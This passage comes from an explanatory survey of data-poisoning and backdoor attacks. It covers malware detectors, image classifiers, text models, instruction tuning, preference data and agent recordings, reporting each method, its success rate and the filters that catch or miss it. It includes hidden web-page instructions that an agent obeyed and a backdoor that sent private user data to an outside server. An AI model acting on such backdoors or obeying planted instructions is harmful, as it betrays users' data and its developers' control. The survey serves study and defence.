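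| Android, 30 editable features | Linear classifier | 2% | 43% |

The first two rows overstate the threat, because many features depend on a program's contents and an attacker cannot freely change them. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could change in ordinary Windows programs. With only these, the attack was much weaker at the same poisoning rate, though a detector that misses half of the marked malware is still very useful to a criminal. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made the attack on LightGBM about as strong as in the first row.

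Severi and colleagues tried to add the trigger to real files, using 100 harmless programs and 100 malicious ones. Some were unsuitable, mostly because they were too large. All the harmless programs they could modify kept their benign label, including when two commercial antivirus products scanned them. Of the modified malware, 61% to 66% still worked as its makers intended.

The attacker must know which features the classifier uses, but does not need the classifier itself. A trigger designed using the neural network also worked on LightGBM. The most restricted attacker in the study used the combined strategy with a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and only the 17 editable features. This attacker reduced detection of marked malware by about 11 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40 points at 4%.

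The number of files is a bigger obstacle. One per cent of EMBER is 6,000 files, but 1% of a commercial training set of ten million would be 100,000. Severi and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so their results cannot show whether 6,000 files would be enough for the larger set.

### What the filters caught

Severi and colleagues tried three filters on the poisoned Windows data, using only the 32 most important features. Isolation Forest, which flags samples that are easy to separate from the rest, worked best. When the attacker had chosen the values separately, it removed all 6,000 poison files along with 11,000 to 15,000 clean benign files, and detection of marked malware returned to 99% or more. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the poison.

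Isolation Forest removed only about 200 of the 6,000 files when the attacker used the combined strategy. But this attack was already weak with the 17 editable features, and the poisoned classifiers still detected 83% to 85% of marked malware. The attacker seemed unable to create a strong backdoor that could also survive filtering.

Later experiments have made that choice easier. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on LightGBM with parts of EMBER and of its 2024 successor, at a poisoning rate of 1%. They counted a success only if an unpoisoned classifier detected the marked malware and the poisoned one did not, so evasion caused by the trigger alone did not count. On the newer data, rare trigger values succeeded only 16% of the time when added to randomly chosen benign files, but 99% of the time when added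 to the benign files that most resembled malware. This selection again uses difficult samples, in this case files that are naturally hard to classify.

Isolation Forest still removed all of that poison. However, another method of choosing the values, which accounted for how often they occur together, had a 98.9% success rate on the newer data, and the filter found only 10% of the poison. Utomo and colleagues worked with tables of features without building any files, so these figures apply to a more capable attacker than one who has to produce working programs.

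In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered actual program files. They changed harmless programs so that a detector's score for them moved towards malware, and then added the trigger. With 320 poison files, 1% of the training set, the average success rate against one neural network rose from 5% with the trigger alone to between 65% and 73%, depending on how they altered the files. Against a second network it rose only from 10% to 14%. The results also varied widely between repetitions. To check the labels, they submitted 200 of the altered programs to outside antivirus engines. Five or more engines, a common threshold for calling a file malicious, flagged only 1% of them. The attacker in this experiment could query the detector and read its scores before the update, access that a company can restrict.

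### The price of a correct label

Correct labels generally make a backdoor harder to plant but also harder to find, according to Kirci and Gursoy and to *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in models that process both images and text. A reviewer who compares each sample with its label will find nothing wrong, and a check for unusual labels will not flag the samples. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that the choice of labels strongly affects which defences are possible.

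For images, the number of samples an attack needs has fallen sharply. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a faint chequered pattern to 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images of the target class, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, and 74% of the time with only one image. With the same 20 images and the same limit, the method of Turner and colleagues succeeded 0.6% of the time, though this is a harsh test of the older method, which had needed 300 images with a faint trigger.

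Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between photographs, rather than making the images harder to classify. A change of 10 is easy to overlook in a quantity that typically varies by 50 between photographs, but obvious in one that varies by 2. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel stands out statistically even when people can hardly see it. Random noise of the same maximum strength succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The attacker can design the pattern without a substitute model or training images, and needs only pictures of the target class to put it on.

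Twenty images are not always enough. With that many, the attack had success rates of only 36% and 50% on two transformer networks, a newer type of image model. On larger photographs from 100 classes, Yang and colleagues used 520 images, 40% of the target class, to reach 84%. They replaced existing images, as many experimenters do. An attacker who instead added 520 images to an intact class of 1,300 would supply only 29% of the enlarged class, and the result might differ.

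Seven established defences failed to remove the backdoor or reliably find the poison images. Blurring the images was more effective, because it smooths out the differences between neighbouring pixels. Stronger blurring reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. Yang and colleagues then switched to a coarser pattern, which survives blurring better, and increased the number of poison images from 20 to 100. The success rate recovered to between 51% and 71%.

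## Injected text that does not contain the trigger

In all the attacks described so far, the poison samples contained the trigger, even if only faintly, so a defender who suspects a trigger can search for it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor whose trigger was a film's title, using poison samples that did not share a single token with the title. The backdoor made a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative mark negative reviews of that film as positive. A company that noticed these errors and searched its training data for the title would find none of the poison samples. The attacker also had nothing to do after training, because anyone who reviews the film supplies the trigger.

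### How a sample can teach an absent trigger

A training sample changes a model only through its gradient, which measures how the model's error on that sample would change if each weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Two texts that produce the same gradient therefore have the same effect on the weights, even if they share no words.

This could not happen in the logistic classifier from the first section. The trigger there had its own weight w, and a sample without the trigger left w unchanged. A language model instead represents each token as a list of numbers and processes all the lists with the same weights. Take a tiny model that gives every word two numbers and adds them up over the whole text to get a pair (e₁, e₂). Its score for "positive" is

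s = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂

Suppose the trigger's numbers are (3, 1) and both weights are −1. The trigger scores −4, which gives a 1.8% probability of "positive". The attacker adds a sample labelled "positive" that consists of two other words, whose numbers are (2, 0) and (1, 1). These add up to (3, 1), so the sample changes the weights exactly as the trigger would. One training step of size 0.5 moves the weights to about 0.47 and −0.51. The trigger now scores 0.91, a probability of 71%, although the sample did not contain it.

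In a real model the match is only approximate, and clean samples that contain the two other words partly undo the change. Training a text classifier also adjusts the numbers that represent each word, but a sample without the trigger does not change the trigger's numbers. This may be one reason this kind of poison is weaker.

### Two nested problems

To find such samples, the attacker has to solve two nested problems. The inner problem, which the developer solves by training the model, is to find the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean data D and the poison P. The outer problem is to choose P so that these weights produce the target behaviour. The attacker measures success with a second loss, L_adv, which is low when the model shows that behaviour, for example when it labels 50 negative sentences about the film as positive. An exact solution would require training a complete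 model for every candidate P.

The usual shortcut simulates a single training step:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L_train(D ∪ P; θ)

Here θ is the weights of a model the attacker already has, η is the step size, and ∇L_train is the gradient of the training loss. The attacker calculates L_adv at θ′, finds a change to the poison that would lower it, makes that change, and repeats.

For a small training step, L_adv falls most when the gradient of the training loss points in the same direction as the gradient of L_adv. The attacker cannot change the clean data's contribution to the training gradient, so the best poison is text whose gradient points in the same direction as that of L_adv. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) optimized poison directly for this match and caused a network to misclassify one chosen photograph. Goldblum and colleagues report that this required less computation than an earlier method that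 simulated the training steps. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) later used gradient matching to plant a backdoor in image classifiers without putting the trigger in any training image.

Text is harder to optimise than images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a word with a different one. Wallace and colleagues began with sentences that contained the trigger phrase and had the wrong label. They replaced one token at a time, using the gradient to shortlist replacements and then testing each one, until no token of the phrase was left. A real attacker would not know the weights of the developer's model, so the researchers calculated the gradients on several clean models of their own, which differed in their random starting weights and amount of training.

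### Films, phones and iced coffee

The first experiment used a standard collection of film reviews with 67,439 training examples, most of them fragments of longer sentences. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to label reviews as positive or negative. They tried three trigger phrases: "James Bond: No Time to Die", "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor". For each phrase, they tested the model on 100 negative sentences that contained it. With 50 poison examples that included the trigger phrase, the model labeled all of these sentences positive for every phrase. With 50 poison examples that did not include it, the model labeled 49% of the sentences with the James Bond title positive, and this rate varied between phrases. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

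For the second experiment, Wallace and colleagues took a language model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned it on about 50,000 Reddit comments. They tried to make it write something negative after the words "Apple iPhone". The third experiment used a German-to-English translation model trained from scratch on 160,239 sentence pairs. They tried to make it translate the German word for iced coffee as "hot coffee", and counted only exact matches in 36 test sentences. They relaxed the rule for the poison here, allowing it to contain "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot".

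| Task and trigger | Poison with the trigger | Poison without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Review classifier, James Bond title | 50 examples: 100% | 50 examples: 49% |
| Text generation, "Apple iPhone" | negative texts begin at about 50 examples | 150 examples: nearly 20% negative |
| Translation, "iced coffee" | more than 30 examples: 100% | 150 examples: over 40% |

Hiding the trigger therefore made the attack considerably weaker in all three tasks. For translation, the attacker needed several times as many examples to reach less than half the success rate. The 150 examples were also repeated copies of a smaller set, so a developer who removes duplicates would reduce their number.

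These poison samples hid the trigger but not always the target behaviour. In the iPhone experiment, the search replaced the product's name with odd alternatives such as "Microsoft iPad", but the rest of the sentence was still a complaint about a phone. Looking for "iPhone" in the training data would have missed this sample, but looking for harsh comments about phones might have found it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to code suggestions by keeping part of the unwanted code out of the poison, which again lowered the success rate.

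### Looking for the poison by other means

Wallace and colleagues tested three defences on the review classifier, the simplest of which was to stop training early. The backdoor formed more slowly than the model's general accuracy improved, so a shorter training run weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy somewhat. They showed this for poison that contained the James Bond title. A developer who doesn't know about the attack cannot measure its success rate, so cannot tell when to stop.

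The second defence used a small language model, GPT-2, to rank the training sentences by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. A person would read the most unlikely sentences first. Excluding fragments, there were 6,970 sentences to check, 50 of which were poison examples. After reading 622 sentences, about 9%, the reader would have found only 18 of the poison examples on average. This is four times as many as a random selection would contain, but unusual sentences written by film critics also ranked high.

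The third defence assumes that the developer has identified the trigger. It ranks training sentences by how close their internal representations in the model are to that of a misclassified review containing the trigger. This worked better than perplexity for much of the poison, but finding 42 of the 50 poisoned examples meant checking 1,555 sentences. A developer who deleted them all without reading them would lose 1,513 clean sentences, over a fifth of the training set.

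The third defence is limited because many of the poison examples did not resemble reviews of the film, and before poisoning, the model represented many of them as less similar to those reviews than ordinary training sentences were. This is consistent with the gradient explanation, since training on a text can change the weights in the way the attacker wants even if the model does not represent it as similar to the reviews.

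### A secret that is absent from the corpus

Wallace and colleagues added the poison during fine-tuning or while a small translation model was learning its only task. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried gradient matching in the pretraining of language models. They wanted the model to answer a secret prompt of 256 random tokens with a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens, and they kept both the prompt and the complete response out of the training data.

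They looked for a set of poison texts x₁, …, xₙ that maximises

cos(∇L_secret, ∇L(x₁) + … + ∇L(xₙ))

The first gradient is the one that training on the secret response after the secret prompt would produce. The second is the sum of the gradients from ordinary next-token training on the poison texts. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To optimise the texts, Bouaziz and colleagues temporarily replaced each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They could adjust the weights gradually, as with the pixels of an image, and drew actual tokens from the mixture at the end.

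The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, all pretrained from scratch. The two smaller models were trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and 0.003% in most experiments. At 5 billion tokens, 0.003% is 150,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests.

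In the example that Bouaziz and colleagues published, the poison texts repeat runs of two and three tokens from the end of the secret sequence, where the response is. Searching the corpus for parts of the response would therefore find matches, though searching for the full response would not. No text in the corpus states the link between the prompt and the response. The model cannot have learned this link just from seeing their tokens together, since the result was much weaker when Bouaziz and colleagues placed single tokens from the prompt and the response together in random text.

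### Proving that someone used a dataset

Bouaziz and colleagues mainly intended the method to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on the data. The owner adds the poison before publishing the data and later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model. Planting the secret directly would work better, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word, which would hide the evidence.

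The test needs only the model's most likely next tokens, for example the top 20, which some commercial services reveal. The vocabulary in the experiments had 49,136 tokens. If a model has never trained on the poisoned data, a randomly chosen response token is among its top 20 predictions with probability

20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.04%

The number of hits over the whole response then follows a binomial distribution. With a response of five tokens, the probability of at least one hit by chance is about 0.2%, and that of at least two is about 1 in 600,000. The probability of getting at least the observed number of hits by chance is the p-value, which is the risk of accusing an innocent developer. The calculation is valid only if the owner chose the response at random, before seeing what the model predicts.

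With four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A test that compared the model's loss on the same secrets with an assumed normal distribution gave about 10⁻¹⁵ and required access to all of the model's probabilities. The smaller models learned less. In one experiment with a five-token response, the share of response tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these shares, but those tokens came from the same sources as the pretraining data, so the experiment does not show whether the secret would survive chatbot training.

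The results also seem to vary between secrets. With the same model size, amount of data and poisoning rate, the middle model's share of response tokens in the top 20 was 80% in that experiment but only 25% in another. In the second experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the training data twice while keeping the amount of poison constant. The share stayed at 25% after the first doubling and fell to 20% after the second, which suggests that the amount of poison mattered more than its proportion.

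This is less alarming as an attack than the p-values make it seem. Finding a token among the model's top 20 predictions is strong statistical evidence, but the model may never write that token. Bouaziz and colleagues show an example in which a model wrote out the secret response, but they tested only meaningless responses to meaningless prompts and did not try to make a model produce harmful text.

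### What the attacker must know

Gradient-matched poison requires more knowledge of the model than a simple backdoor does, because the attacker has to calculate gradients on a substitute that resembles the developer's model. Wallace and colleagues trained a new model for each attack, so the attacker did not know its weights. But they did not test whether the poison worked on a different architecture, arguing that an attacker could probably guess the right one. They also acknowledged that attacking a real system would require some knowledge of its training data.

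Bouaziz and colleagues found that poison made with any of their three models, which differed in size, affected the other two, and that larger substitute models made more effective poison. Against the smallest model, poison made with a model of the same size gave a p-value of about 0.0008, while poison made with the largest gave about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The models were all transformers, the standard design for language models, with small differences in architecture.

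They also tested a middle-sized model that used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Averaged over two training runs with five secrets, 59% of the response tokens were still in the top 20. The p-values are not valid here, because a response drawn at random from one vocabulary does not look random when another tokenizer splits it.

In the preprint of the same study, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) listed computing cost as a limitation, because the attacker has to pretrain the substitute language model before optimising any poison. Their models were small, and all the experiments together took about 2,000 hours on a single graphics processor. It is unknown whether poison made with so little computing would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

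### Text that nobody would write

The optimised text usually reads badly. One of the review examples was "the problem is that j youth delicious; a stagger to extent lacks focus", labelled positive. Another, also labelled positive, still contained part of the original insult, "a big fat waste of time". A careful reader would reject both, so this attack, like others with wrong labels, depends on nobody checking the poisoned samples. The correctly labelled images in the previous section at least looked like ordinary pictures of their class.

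The pretraining poison is worse, a jumble of names, fragments and stray punctuation. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise it, and a publicly available quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. They say a perplexity filter would also remove it, but the claim is hard to check because they measured an average perplexity of 8.6 and gave no figure for ordinary text. Developers routinely filter web text for quality, and some also have a model rewrite it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this rewriting removes the less natural kinds of poison.

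An attacker could add a penalty for unnatural wording to the optimisation, but this would leave fewer texts to choose from and probably make the gradients match less well. Neither group tested this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary prose that states the trigger openly. This text reads naturally, but a defender who knows the trigger can find it with a simple search.

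## Fabricated examples in instruction and preference data

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three ways to build these datasets: merging existing ones, having another language model write the examples, and curating them by hand. Outsiders can contribute to all three. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out that Google's FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand public datasets, that OpenAI collects prompts from its customers, and that the makers of Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection, encourage anyone to submit tasks.

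These datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes, so each example has more influence on the model. Alpaca, an open chatbot from 2023, was trained on 52,000 examples. Fifty-two fabricated examples would be 0.1% of that set, but about 0.000005% of a crawl of a billion web pages. Developers also train on fine-tuning data several times, between three and ten times in the instruction-tuning experiments below.

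### A phrase tied to the wrong answer

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model classify text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen phrase, usually "James Bond". They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five about sentiment and five about toxic comments. They added between 20 and 400 poison examples to five of the ten datasets. In the stronger version of the attack, these were negative sentences that contained the phrase but were labeled "positive".

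To choose effective sentences, Wan and colleagues used a linear model much like the logistic classifier in the first section. Its score s adds up a weight for each word or phrase, multiplied by the number of times it occurs. For an example labelled "positive", the gradient for the trigger's weight w_T is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^s) = −x_T (1 − p)

Here x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs and p is the model's probability for "positive". A sentence that mentions the trigger once and has p = 0.98 raises the weight by an amount proportional to 0.02. A sentence that mentions the trigger three times and has p = 0.2 raises the weight by an amount proportional to 2.4, which is 120 times as much. The most effective poisoned examples therefore repeat the trigger in text that the model classifies as negative.

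The test used negative examples from 13 other classification datasets, including product reviews, insults and hate speech, with the trigger phrase inserted. After training on data that included 100 mislabelled poison examples, about 2% of the total, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. With more poison examples, the rate approached 100%, and accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. Even "this talentless actor", an insult, worked as a trigger for positive classifications.

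The attack also worked with correct labels, but less well. Its success rate was 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Most of these examples were only faintly positive, so the model still had an error to reduce, as with the hard-to-classify images described earlier. This version would also work if the developer relabelled the submitted texts.

Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the attack succeeded more than twice as often on the 3-billion-parameter model as on the 770-million-parameter one. The 11-billion-parameter model was about as vulnerable as the 3-billion-parameter model, where the attack's success rate was already close to the maximum.

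### Tasks that contained no poison

The task in all 13 test datasets was to judge whether a text was good or bad in some respect, so the model only had to apply its new rule to similar questions. Wan and colleagues also tried a harder attack, designed to make the model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. They trained on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested on 119 tasks from other categories, such as writing titles. In the most effective poison examples, the answer was the trigger phrase itself, whatever the instruction was.

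On the new tasks, the poisoned model often did not even repeat the trigger phrase. Its answers to texts containing the phrase averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Inserting the phrase lowered the poisoned model's scores by an average of 39.3 points. It lowered an unpoisoned model's scores by about 8 points, partly because the reference answers no longer matched the altered texts.

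The effect spread to new tasks only if the poison covered many tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 poison examples into two tasks, scores on the new tasks fell by 10.6 points, barely more than they fell without poison. The same number of examples spread over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. With two tasks, the model can probably learn a rule that applies only to them, whereas across 36 tasks the phrase is the main thing the poison examples have in common.

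In this experiment the largest model was the most resistant. Its scores fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the finding that larger models seem more susceptible, but that finding held only for the attack on positive and negative judgements.

### The cost of filtering

Wan and colleagues tried to remove the poison by deleting the training examples with the highest loss. A wrong label usually causes a high loss, at least until the model has memorised it. After two rounds of training, deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the 100 poison examples. Retraining on the rest reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%.

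The timing mattered because after six rounds the model had also learned the poisoned examples, so removing half of them meant deleting 53.2% of the training set. Before any fine-tuning, many clean examples also had a high loss, and removing half of the poison meant deleting 22.4%.

Stopping training early also helped, as it had in the experiment on film reviews. With two rounds of training instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time and accuracy was 4.5% lower. Smaller training steps also weakened the attack, which then succeeded 29.9% of the time, but accuracy was 8.0% lower. A developer who does not know whether the data are poisoned would have to accept these losses as a precaution.

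### A topic as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a topic as the trigger. They told a stronger "teacher" model to answer ordinary questions about the topic in a subtly negative way. Each poison example contained a question and the teacher's answer, but not the instruction to be negative. The model trained on these examples then answered questions about the topic as if a hidden instruction, the "virtual prompt", came with them.

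The researchers replaced some of Alpaca's training examples with poisoned ones and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 26, it rose to 26%. The table gives the share of negative answers with 520 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, and the teacher's share when it was given the instruction explicitly.

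| Topic | Alpaca without poison | Alpaca with poison | Teacher with open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

Adding more poisoned examples did not raise the rates further, because some questions ask for plain facts or a person's achievements and leave little room for criticism. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to influence because the pretraining data already contained so much discussion of it. But the teacher model, which was not trained on poisoned data, shows the same differences between topics, so the questions may explain those differences.

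A trigger can be a topic rather than a specific string, because the backdoor needs only a feature that separates the poison samples from the rest. A pretrained language model already represents what a text is about, so fine-tuning only has to connect that representation to a tone. Like any trigger, the topic must also be rare in the clean data, and a general collection of 52,000 instructions probably has few questions about any one politician.

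Two comparisons support this explanation. In the first, Yan and colleagues attached the negative instruction to random questions instead, using AutoPoison, the method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. Only 10.5% of the answers about Biden were then negative. In the second, the trigger was any request for Python code, and the target behaviour was adding a harmless extra line. With 520 poison examples, the model added the line to 39.6% of its Python answers and 3.0% of its Java answers. The test problems had a different format from the poison examples, so the model was probably not relying on a fixed wording. It could have done so in the Biden experiment, since most questions about him presumably contain his name.

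The quality of answers about Biden, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, while the quality of general answers hardly changed. In most settings, Yan and colleagues could remove most of the poisoned examples by having ChatGPT rate each training example, because a slanted answer does not quite fit a neutral question. The filtering worked less well for abortion and for positive answers about Biden. Telling the trained model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its slanted answers.

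### A task as the trigger

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a type of task as the trigger in *PoisonForge*. The attacker wanted the model to mention a certain year, animal, place or person whenever it wrote a poem or story. They tested 12 newer open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Each training set contained 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks and 10 poison examples from the target task.

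The attack counted as successful if the output mentioned the target at least once. On the easiest of three writing tasks, which gave the model only a title, it succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The unwanted words appeared in only 0.47% of outputs for other tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point. Model size made little difference.

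The design of the poison mattered much more. Mentioning a fixed target five times in each example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, the rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts. The attack was also weaker on more constrained tasks, succeeding 12.3% of the time when the story had to include given facts.

Some models learned a general rule from the ten examples. When the target was any year between 1970 and 2025, the poison contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39. With famous people, the models mostly repeated the two or three names from the examples instead of generalising, and the attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time.

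The experiment probably makes the threat look greater than it is, because the clean data contained no examples of the target task. Poisoned samples made up 1% of the training set but 100% of the examples for that task. If a developer's data included ordinary poems, they would dilute the poisoned ones.

Second, the main results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across three models, Sun and colleagues measured an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute the difference to LoRA concentrating the changes in fewer weights. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which makes each training step larger. This may explain part of the difference, since smaller steps weakened the attack in Wan and colleagues'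 experiments. With LoRA, training the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers also reduced the success rate, from 38.6% to 17.7%.

### Human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, the developer trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the harmful answer to each one as preferred.

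The reward model was easy to corrupt. When 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) were poisoned, its accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from around 75% to just over 40%, so it picked the harmful one of the two answers more often than not. Its accuracy on other prompts did not change. But corrupting the final language model took at least 5% (about 2,100 comparisons), at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

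The difference arises because the annotator labels the reward model's training data directly but influences the language model only indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. To learn the backdoor, the language model must receive a prompt with the trigger, happen to write a harmful answer and get a high score for it. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some wrong ratings because honest annotators often disagree.

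A 3% share was enough when the reinforcement-learning phase was longer or the attack was limited to one harmful subject. All these figures are for a developer who uses the same prompts in both phases and does not check for dishonest ratings.

### Recordings of agents at work

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools or websites. To train one cheaply, developers record a stronger model doing tasks and fine-tune a smaller model on the recordings, which pair the input the stronger model received at each step with the action it took next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) added fabricated recordings to the training data in which a trigger led to an action that sent private user data to an outside server.

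In a simulated shop where the agent used tools, adding 40 poison samples to 4,000 clean ones had no effect. The attack succeeded about 1% of the time with 80 poison samples and 97% of the time with 100. On web tasks with about 45,000 clean samples, the attack first had any effect at 225 poison samples and succeeded 99.1% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones did. The trigger had to read naturally, however. At a poisoning rate of 5% on the web tasks, 100 tokens of plausible text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time.

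An attacker can also poison the data without submitting a recording. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues hid an instruction in a web page or in a tool's output, where the stronger model read and obeyed it. The resulting recording became poisoned training data for the smaller model. Training with 200 such samples raised the rate at which the smaller model obeyed the same instruction from 17% to 100% in the shop setting, and training with 1,242 raised it from 41% to 92% in the web setting.

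Further training did not reliably remove backdoors. When Boisvert and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a poisoned shop agent, it completed more tasks, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger did not appear in the training tasks, and the reward depended only on completing them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning sometimes erased backdoors and sometimes left them partly or fully intact.

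### Answers written by a poisoned model

Developers also train language models on answers written by other language models. If the model that writes the answers has a backdoor, the model trained on them might inherit it. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary poison rarely spreads this way. Less than 0.1% of the answers that their poisoned models wrote contained the attacker's content. This is because the developer training the new model chooses the questions, usually from public datasets, real users or paid contributors, and few of the questions touch on the attacker's topic. In the collections they examined, at most 0.24% of questions did.

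This protection may be weaker than it looks from the percentages. In a collection of 939,343 questions, 0.09% is about 845 questions. If the poisoned model slanted 40% of its answers to them, the second model would receive about 340 slanted examples and few answers from other sources to offset them. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chaudhari and colleagues in which a bias from as few as 25 poison samples passed to a second model and grew stronger.

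Liang and colleagues also made the poison spread more easily by placing the attacker's message inside answers to unrelated questions. The first model repeated the message without any trigger, and the attack worked about as well on the second model as on the first. But readers can more easily notice a message that appears in unrelated answers.

### Who can contribute, and who checks

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. An outsider's chances of doing the same depend on how the developer collects the data. An open collection such as Super-NaturalInstructions invites submissions, but its maintainers can still read and reject them. Careful reading would catch a hostile review labelled "positive", but probably not a faintly positive review with the same label. When a company collects prompts from its customers, a customer controls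 the question but not necessarily the answer, so an attack with correct labels is again more realistic than one with wrong labels.

Yan and colleagues describe two other routes. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset and persuade developers to use it, or work for them as an annotator. They also concede that instruction-tuning data is "not easily accessible" to an attacker. Rando and Tramèr used a feedback dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which the same annotator wrote each prompt and rated the answers. Having someone else rate the answers would make this attack harder. Searching for harmful prompts would not help, because such datasets include them on purpose to teach the model what to refuse.

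Recordings of agents may be the easiest training data for an attacker to reach, since the attacker only needs a page that the recording model visits. The web recordings in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment had to pass two automatic checks, but these tested whether the actions made sense for the task, not whether they were safe. Four models built to detect unsafe content flagged at most 8% of the fabricated recordings. One of the four caught 69% of the web recordings that contained a hidden instruction, with no false alarms, but it missed about 380, and the direct attack had begun to work at 225. A developer can also have a language model rewrite every example before training. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) did this in *Be Kind, Rewrite* and reduced the average success rate of five backdoor attacks from 74.6% to 30.7%.

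## How many injected documents are needed as models grow

Because a few dozen poison samples are a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, researchers studying pretraining poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in a 2024 study. Under this assumption, attacks become impractical as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, named after the 2022 model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this means 260 billion tokens, and an attacker controlling 0.1% would have to write 260 million of them.

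There were reasons to doubt that attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution of the poison by additional clean data. And when Bouaziz and colleagues quadrupled the clean data in one of their experiments with secret responses, the effect of the poison weakened only slightly.

### Seventy-two models

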